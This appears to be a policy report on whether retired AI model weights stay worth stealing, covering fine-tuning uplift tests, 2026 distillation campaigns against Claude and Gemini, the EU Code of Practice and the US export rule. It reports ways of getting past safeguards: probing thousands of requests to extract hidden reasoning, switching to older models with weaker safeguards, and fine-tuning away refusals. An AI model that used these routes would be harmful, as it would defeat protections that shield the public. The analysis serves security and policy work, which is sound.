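Training for hacking achieved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. It failed every attack on the simulated networks unless OpenAI gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, which had little to do with security. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed.

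OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b &amp; gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most biology tests, another open-weight model with no extra training already scored about as well as the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI decided that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

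OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but its study probably overstates the marginal risk from gpt-oss. The company did not give the rival open models the same training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was limited and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

The modest gains also fit the pattern in the academic results. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools, and did not expect dramatic changes from more training. The Qwen models of 2024 had far more room to improve. A retired model from 2025 or later will probably respond to further training more like gpt-oss did, at least with the training methods of its own time.

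### Testing an archive again

Later training methods may work better than those OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A year after OpenAI's study, GLM-5.3, whose training included hacking exercises, scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have made other changes, but the result suggests that OpenAI's failure was partly due to the limits of 2025 techniques. A single test when a model retires may therefore not show what a thief could do with it two years later.

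*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a framework for such tests on models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. It examines whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data still works after malicious fine-tuning, and how little fine-tuning an attacker would need. Casper and colleagues list evaluation after tampering among the field's open technical problems, so companies have no settled procedure to follow.

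A useful test of an archived model would follow OpenAI's, except that the company should give the archived model and the best open-weight model the same data, tools and training budget before comparing them on the abilities an attacker would want. Training only the archived model would exaggerate the danger. In the example where the gap widens, it would suggest an uplift of 4 percentage points (8% against 4%) when the real uplift is 2.

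Repeating this for every stored model each year would be expensive, and each test creates a more dangerous file that the company has to guard or delete. Research on old open models can show when a new test is worthwhile. Academics and companies regularly try new methods on the Qwen2.5 models and publish the scores. If a method makes those models much better at hacking or biology, companies should retest their archived models from the same period.

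## Distillation campaigns against closed models: what an old model is worth as a teacher

A thief can train a stolen model further or use it to train a different one. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, retrained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. An old model that nobody would choose to run might still be good at something that a newer open-weight model could learn from it. The best evidence on what copiers want from a teacher comes from 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described how others were collecting their closed models' outputs on a large scale.

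### Learning from words and from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more, and then picks one. Customers usually see only the picks. Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "The patient's fever came from a", and that only four words are possible (the figures are invented):

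| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 60% | 60% |
| bacterium | 30% | 10% |
| parasite | 8% | 10% |
| toxin | 2% | 20% |

If the teacher writes "virus", a student trained on the text learns only that "virus" came next. Its error on this example is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51, and training reduces the error by pushing the student's probability for "virus" towards 100%. The example doesn't show that the student's probability is ten times too high for "toxin" and three times too low for "bacteria". The student could learn this from many answers to the same question, but rare words take a long time to appear. There is a 13% chance that "toxin" would not appear in 100 answers.

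A student that learns from the full probabilities can correct its figures for bacteria, parasites and toxins all at once. The usual measure of the mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's and adds up the results:

> 0.6 ln(0.6/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.1) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.27

The sum reaches zero only when every probability matches. A student trained on unlimited text samples would reach the same result, so the advantage of training on the probabilities is that it takes fewer examples.

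Anyone with the weights can read these probabilities directly, ask as many questions as the hardware allows, and ignore account bans. They can also read the model's reasoning, which companies increasingly hide from customers. Google typically shows customers a summary, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), but the service produces that summary, so someone running a stolen copy could still read the full reasoning.

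These advantages have limits. The thief has to pay for the computing, and the teacher's full probabilities are easiest to use when the student divides text into the same tokens. Models from different companies often divide text differently.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anyone copying a model without access to its weights must query the company's own service. On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no culprit and said its systems had recognised the attempt in real time. On the same day, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models to train its next model. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

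Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven Chinese developers, including those three. The table gives Anthropic's counts for individual campaigns.

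| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced in February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Announced in February | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Announced in February | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Coding sessions to use as training data |
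| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if it was active for the full three months. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports an earlier Anthropic count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the later count's period, so the two counts should not be added.

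Some developers collected outputs in less direct ways. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and trained on saved exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

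China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a response to American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by June 25. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

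Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that they depend on copying. The American government supports its account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But some of its details are unreliable. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied by the middle of that year. Chinese developers very likely trained on American models' outputs on a large scale, but it is less certain how much each one took or how much that helped.

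### Copiers mostly chose current models

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In its September account, Anthropic names four Claude models as targets: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and the newer Fable, all released in 2026. Opus 4 was on sale until June 15 and Opus 4.1 until August, so copiers could have used either for at least part of that period. This suggests a teacher model loses much of its appeal within a few months of being surpassed.

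The campaigns are weaker evidence about retired models, because copiers could choose only models that were still available. Copiers also faced restrictions, and one who expects a ban at any moment has good reason to use the available requests on the best model. Someone with stolen weights would not face those restrictions and could query an old model for years.

The government's lists also include older models. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a July 2025 model, on data from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The agencies also list GPT-3 among Moonshot's teachers and Gemini 1 among MiniMax's. They do not explain why the companies chose these models. Price may have mattered more than quality, since developers need large amounts of ordinary training data as well as examples of difficult reasoning.

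A direct test of how fast a teacher loses value would be to train identical students on the outputs of older and newer teachers. None of the accounts of the campaigns reports such a test, but benchmark scores give a rough idea. Ten months after R1's release, Sina Weibo's small Qwen model had caught up with it on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, so R1 probably had little left to teach that model about competition mathematics. But R1 was still far ahead on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. An old teacher therefore loses its value sooner for some skills than for others, and it may keep an advantage in factual knowledge long after students have caught up in reasoning.

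### Open-weight models are free teachers

A closed model is worth distilling without permission only if it is a better teacher than the models anyone can download. Developers can see all of an open-weight model's reasoning and probabilities and ask it unlimited questions. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. The teachers used by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, included gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI.

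Querying a stolen model is unlikely to be much cheaper than querying a hosted one, either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, an average invented for illustration, the total would be about 302 billion tokens. The table compares the cost of generating that many tokens, using RAND's upper estimate for running stolen weights and the prices in Fortune for hosted models.

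| Teacher | Price per million tokens | Cost of 302 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model, by RAND's 2024 estimate | up to $5.00 | up to $1.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4, hosted | $0.87 | about $260,000 |
| GLM-5.2, hosted | $4.40 | about $1.3 million |
| Claude Fable, hosted | $50.00 | about $15 million |

Theft would save a copier a lot of money compared with paying for Fable, but little or nothing compared with using an open model. Many projects also need far fewer answers. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Unlimited access is more useful for grading, because a student in reinforcement learning may make millions of attempts, and a teacher has to judge each one if a program can't.

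If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, as NSA, CISA and FBI state, then anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities of a 2026 frontier model. Distillation like this makes older Claude models less useful to steal, but it increases the absolute risk, because Anthropic expects copies made this way to lack the original's safeguards.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that those distilling American models could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Stealing the weights could therefore still give someone the capabilities that distillation misses.

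### Skills that newer models guard more tightly

An old model could be a better teacher than newer ones if their safeguards block distillation. Anthropic describes such a case from the summer of 2026. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai set out to copy the hacking skills of American models. It tried Fable first, but Fable's safeguards disrupted the attempt. Z.ai's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker.

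This shows that weaker safeguards can make an older model more attractive, but Z.ai used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers from the other company's model. Opus 4.6 was at most about six months old at the time. An old model may stay useful longer as a grader than as a source of answers, since recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one.

Z.ai also had its own GLM-5.2, released in June, which matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tests. If the grading came after that release, Z.ai still saw some benefit in using an outside model that did no better than its own on those tests. It may have wanted a second opinion, or Opus 4.6 may have been better at grading than its scores suggest. Either way, a closed model can still be useful to a copier after an open model matches its scores.

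Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the less guarded Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Sonnet 4 was deprecated. Anthropic judged that both models had provided mostly clerical help. The case shows that people do fall back on weaker models to avoid safeguards, although this researcher was not distilling them. Retiring a model can remove that option, but theft of its weights would restore it.

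Safeguards on particular subjects protect less than they seem to, because a copier can train on exchanges about harmless subjects. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people develop dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without dangerous examples. If most of it would, copiers have less need for an old model without safeguards as a teacher.

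The evidence that an old model is worth stealing as a teacher is therefore strongest for hacking, but only where the old model is still ahead of the free ones. Mythos Preview probably meets that condition. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it, which is unsurprising because the public cannot use it. A thief with its weights could generate complete examples of long attacks, which GLM-5.3 still appears to handle less well, and use them to train an open model. The thief could then publish a student model that is cheaper to run than Mythos Preview, which could also help attackers who cannot afford to run the original.

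### Reasoning that companies now hide

The accused developers worked hard to obtain Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic says Z.ai used 770,609 exchanges over ten days to clean up reasoning it had captured. It also says one developer tried more than 12,000 different requests to find out which would reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on those that worked.

Companies have since made this harder, though not impossible. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that security researchers at Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

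There is thus good evidence that copiers value hidden reasoning, but it is only an inference that they would want it from a retired model. Models from before late 2024 did not usually reason at length, so a thief who stole one would find little reasoning to copy. Later models usually do, but so do R1 and GLM-5.2, whose reasoning anyone can read for free. A retired model's reasoning would be worth stealing only if student models learned more from it than from an open model's, and the published accounts of the campaigns do not compare the two.

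### Design and training choices

A rival could also study the stolen model's files, which would show the size and arrangement of its layers. Comparing its weights with those of other models might suggest how its developer trained it. The files would not contain the training data, the code, or a record of failed experiments, which may be the more valuable secrets.

The campaigns show some demand for this kind of knowledge. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. But Alibaba was asking Claude to do engineering work, not examining how Claude was built, so any estimate of what an old model's design is worth to a rival rests on reasoning alone. That value probably falls as open-weight developers publish their own designs and methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. But if a company keeps the same design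 for several generations, an old model's file could reveal secrets about its current models.

This loss would be mostly commercial, since knowing how many layers a model has does little to help a criminal break into a network. However, the weights of an older, related model may also help attackers study a company's current models, and an open-weight model from another developer would help them less.

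## The EU Code of Practice and the US export rule: protection that ends when open models catch up

Once free models can do the same work as an old closed model, a thief gains little from stealing it, whether to run it or to train another model on its answers. In 2025, EU and US regulators built this reasoning into policy. The EU's Code of Practice lifts the duty to secure a model's weights once a better model is free to download. A US export rule, which the Trump administration dropped within months, would have lifted controls on closed weights on similar grounds. Both used simpler tests than the formula for added harm, and such tests can misclassify an old model that is weak overall but still strong at something dangerous.

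### Commitment 6 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Code, which independent experts drafted, gives companies a way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which publish many of the best open-weight models, are not on the list of signatories.

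Commitment 6 of the EU Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety &amp; Security Chapter*, requires signatories to protect a model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access until its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The requirement does not apply if "the model's capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

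The Code's duty to secure a model's weights continues after the developer takes the model off the market, although the duty to monitor it for problems ends then. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old weights, so it cannot end the security duty by deleting them. It would have to publish them or qualify for the exemption.

Each signatory decides which attackers it will defend against, but the list must include insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The exemption removes all of these security requirements, with no intermediate level.

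The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions covered cybersecurity (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). A company that used the exemption to stop guarding an old model might therefore have to defend that decision.

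### Whether Claude Opus 4 is "inferior"

The chapter's lead drafters gave Claude Opus 4 as an example of the models it covers. Whether Commitment 6 still protects the retired model's weights depends on the meaning of "inferior", which the Code's glossary does not define.

| Meaning of "inferior" | Evidence | Is Opus 4 exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable overall | Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above the newer Opus 4.5 in April 2026 | Almost certainly |
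| Less capable at hacking | GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 or better in June 2026 | Almost certainly |
| Less capable at biology | GLM-5.2 is probably ahead, but nobody has published a direct comparison | Probably |
| Less capable in every dangerous skill after equal further training | Nobody has published such a test | Unknown |

If the exemption depends on overall ability, Opus 4 became exempt about two months before it retired, while customers were still using it. Commitment 6 does not distinguish between models on sale and models in storage.

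A test for each dangerous skill would be harder to pass. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Evaluators have compared the hacking skills of open and closed models several times, but have compared them much less often on the other three risks.

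Another part of the Code contains such a test, which lets signatories skip some evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general ability or on tests specific to that risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must leave a safety margin for measurement error. One could argue that the drafters left these conditions out of Commitment 6 on purpose, since they included them here.

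The argument against reading "inferior" as a general ranking seems stronger. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A free model that is better at writing software is no use to a thief who wants help with a biological virus. A general ranking would therefore remove protection from old models that are still dangerous.

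Some of the wording is stricter than the marginal argument requires. An archived model is not "inferior" to an open model that only equals it, although a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. A single downloadable model also has to be better on its own. If one free model beat Opus 4 at hacking and another beat it at biology, an attacker could use both, but Anthropic could not combine them to claim the exemption.

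### Which version, and who decides

For this comparison, the glossary defines a "model" as a single version. Developers often have several versions of a model, including some made for testing that don't refuse requests. The version that customers used may do badly on dangerous tasks because it refuses them, but a thief can remove the refusals. A fair comparison would use versions of both models that don't refuse.

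The exemption also doesn't specify whether to compare the models before or after more training. Two models with similar scores can respond very differently to the same training, as DeepSeek's experiments with the Qwen models showed. Other parts of the Code do take future changes into account. Signatories must consider a model's "current and expected capabilities" when they decide which attackers to defend against, and the Code lists further training and more computing power per answer among the changes that can invalidate an old risk assessment.

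The company makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies, and Commitment 6 does not require it to announce that it is using the exemption. Signatories must normally update their reports to the AI Office every six months, but only for their most capable models on the market, so a retired model could lose its protection without routine notice. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

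Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance and even as "frontier". Lena proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, which would make companies disclose those choices without telling them what to choose. For an archive, the company could publish which open model it used for comparison, which skills it tested and whether it retrained both models first. Outsiders could check this information, and it would not help a thief much.

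A retired model can also lose protection in a way unrelated to open models. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations (calculations such as additions and multiplications). The Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models would soon exceed that figure and asked the Commission to apply the extra duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

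That would be a poor rule for archives, though it would make sense for deciding which new models deserve attention. If Claude Mythos Preview fell outside the extra duties because the closed GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger, its weights would lose legal protection even though the model could still do things that no open model can.

### The American rule and its moving threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, announced its rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under the rule, described in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need permission to send the weights of certain closed models to many countries. The controls initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Even above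 that threshold, they did not cover open-weight models or closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models".

The threshold would have risen with the largest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would have become free to export.

The rule did much less than the EU Code to protect an archive. It governed transfers abroad and storage in foreign data centres, so a company that kept its old weights in the United States had no new duty to guard them. The conditions for foreign storage were strict. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required data centres that held controlled weights to use dedicated devices, vet their staff and have an outside auditor confirm compliance every year. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to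 the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, they could use only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 0.5 megabits per second.

These conditions never had much effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS later said it planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and replace it with a simpler framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a final version reached the White House for review in February 2026.

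### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

If the rule had survived and Anthropic wanted to store Opus 4 abroad, outsiders could not tell whether the rule applied, because Anthropic has not published how many operations the model's training took. The invented cases below show what could go wrong even if that number were known.

| Closed model's training | Largest open model's training | Abilities | Controlled? | Worth stealing? |
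|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | The open model is better at everything | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | The closed model is better at virology | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | The closed model is better at hacking | No | Yes |

The first case is the most likely for an old model. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a newer open model can overtake an old closed one that was trained with far more. The rule would then keep protecting weights that no attacker needs. That wastes money, but the other two errors are worse because they leave useful weights unprotected.

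Counting operations is particularly bad at capturing new training methods. Sina Weibo's retraining of a small Qwen model took about 3,900 hours on H800 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations a second, the most such a chip can do at the precision commonly used for training, that comes to:

> 3,900 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations

Sina Weibo used about 0.014% of the computation set as the American threshold. The US rule let approved foreign data centres fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. For a model at the threshold, that limit is nearly 1,800 times what Sina Weibo used, so it would hardly have restricted what fine-tuning could add.

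Companies and officials can agree on how many operations it took to train a model. A developer knows the number before training ends and can't change it by choosing a convenient benchmark. This makes training compute useful for deciding which new models to examine, but finding out whether an old model still helps an attacker requires testing the model.

### Companies' clauses about their competitors

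Several AI companies had already written similar conditions into their own safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code. The brief reads Commitment 6 as allowing such comparisons for security, but says it is unclear whether the AI Act allows them for other safeguards.

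| Company | Comparison in its policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
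| Meta | A model is critical only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

The companies wrote most of these clauses with new models in mind, and some would work badly for archived models. Anthropic's version could apply before a competitor had passed the threshold. If Anthropic had relaxed security for an old model on that basis and the competitor had then kept its own model closed, the old model would have become easier to steal while attackers still had no open alternative.

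OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that its own change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition constrains OpenAI when the competitor runs a service with safeguards, but almost not at all when the competitor has published its weights, because any safeguard is more protective than a public download.

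Google DeepMind's clause deals directly with the security of weights, but it compares a model with "other publicly available models that have weaker security". A model can be publicly available as a hosted service while its weights stay secret. An attacker would still have to steal those weights, even if the company's security is weak. The EU exemption is better on this point because it counts only models that people can download.

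Companies also have trouble measuring each other's models. Williams and colleagues note that public claims about a competitor's model may be incomplete or exaggerated, and that commercial pressure may push a company towards the convenient conclusion. Open-weight models largely solve the problem of access because anyone can test them, but a company that wants to save money on security can still choose tests on which its old model looks weak.

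### Anthropic's change of approach in 2026

Anthropic's policy had been moving towards such comparisons for years. The first version, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic added the broader clause, reasoning that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, its own contribution to that risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act if it ever used the clause.

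The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justified this by saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

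This argument is serious for training new models, because a company that stops training alone gives up its position. It is much weaker for archives. Anthropic loses no ground to its competitors by keeping an old model file offline, so their carelessness gives it little reason to stop doing so. The policy partly reflects this difference, since Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment does not depend on what others do.

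### Risk that grows in small steps

The dispute over these clauses is mostly about the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use, and warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

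Suppose, for example, that companies agree never to publish a model that raises a certain attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point, measured against the best model already available.

| Open-weight release | Attacker's success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
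| Second | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Third | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Fourth | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Fifth | 5.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |

Every release is within the limit, but the attacker ends up five times as likely to succeed. The second release would already have exceeded the limit if it were measured against a world without AI.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk just as quickly in smaller steps. Krueger had not seen anyone propose a limit on how fast those steps may add up. Krueger also thinks the concept discourages cooperation, because it judges each company by what it adds to a dangerous situation when the companies should be agreeing not to create one.

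One objection was that Krueger had misread the companies' motives. On this view, people who build advanced AI believe that their participation makes a good outcome more likely, and don't excuse themselves by saying that their share of the danger is small. Krueger replied that the criticism was of the use of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals' motives. The reply is fair, since the clauses in the companies' policies do use the concept this way.

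Another answer was the point about overlapping risks, that each further reckless developer adds less danger than the last. Krueger accepted it but pointed out that it matters less when each risk is small. The arithmetic supports both sides. If an ability has already escaped with probability *p*, and a second company's file would escape with probability *q*, independently of the first, then the second file raises the chance that the ability is loose by:

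> *q* × (1 − *p*)

When both probabilities are 80%, the second file adds only 16 percentage points. When both are 1%, it adds 0.99 points, almost the full 1 point. When the ability is already free to download, *p* is 100%, and the second file adds nothing.

Krueger's objection is therefore strong against companies that excuse themselves by pointing to each other's closed models, since those models will probably not leak in any given year. It gives little reason to guard a file that is worse than a freely downloadable model for every harmful use. The steps in the table above also came from publication, so better archive security would not have prevented them.

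### One more copy, and a world with many

A company can correctly conclude both that another copy of a model adds no harm and that a world in which anyone can have such a model is unacceptable.

Neither the EU exemption nor the American rule resolves the second question. Both treat the best published model as a fixed baseline, so the least cautious publisher anywhere decides when protection for everyone else's old models may end. Williams and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which one company's defection leads others to lower their safeguards at the same time. This race is limited for archived models, because relaxing security for a truly inferior model does not lower the standard for the next release. The danger is that companies will apply the same argument to models that are not inferior.

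Courts may not accept the marginal argument as a defence, either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could say that its precautions would have changed nothing, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. Courts might apply similar reasoning to a company whose stolen model helped someone commit an attack, even if the attacker could have used GLM-5.2. The brief does not attempt a full legal analysis, but the possibility of liability gives companies a reason to keep guarding old weights after the marginal uplift has gone.

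Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A company could report a retired model's uplift against both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. The company could use the post-AI figure to help decide how much security the model file needs, and governments could use the pre-AI figure to help decide how much to spend on vaccines, software repairs and other defences, or whether to restrict the next open release.

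### Reserving the strongest security for models that add risk

A more moderate policy than the EU exemption would keep basic security for every stored model and reserve the strongest security for models that add risk beyond what deployed models already pose. This would leave more security staff for the newest models. Google DeepMind's clause is closer to this policy, since it adjusts the level of security without removing it.

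The proposal works only if "deployed" means downloadable, since a guarded service is at best a partial substitute for a stolen file.

It also has to allow for mistakes. A company can restore its security if it finds that it misjudged an old model, but it can't recover a stolen file. Suppose that relaxing security raises the chance of theft from 0.1% to 2% a year, and that there is a 10% chance that the company is wrong and the old model would raise an attacker's success rate by one percentage point. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected cost of relaxing is:

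> 0.019 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.019 deaths a year for each such attacker

If the attack would kill a million people, the same mistake would cause an average of 19 deaths a year. The 10% doubt may be tolerable for hacking, because evaluators can keep testing old and new models against each other. No published trial compares Opus 4 with an open model in biology, so there the doubt is reason enough to keep the stronger protection, even if a regulator would accept that the model is "inferior" overall.

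## Anthropic's archive: how the number of stored models changes the chance and cost of theft

Anthropic faces decisions about old weights more often each year because it has promised to keep nearly all of its models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The danger from theft depends on how the company stores these models and how many of them can still do something harmful better than free models can, not simply on how many it keeps.

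### Twenty retired models so far

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's public list had 20 retired model identifiers. Anthropic retired seven in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026. Some are closely related, such as Claude 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 in January, and it could retire another 16 models by November 9, 2027 without breaking the minimum dates it has announced. If it retired all of them, the archive would hold at least 37 listed models.

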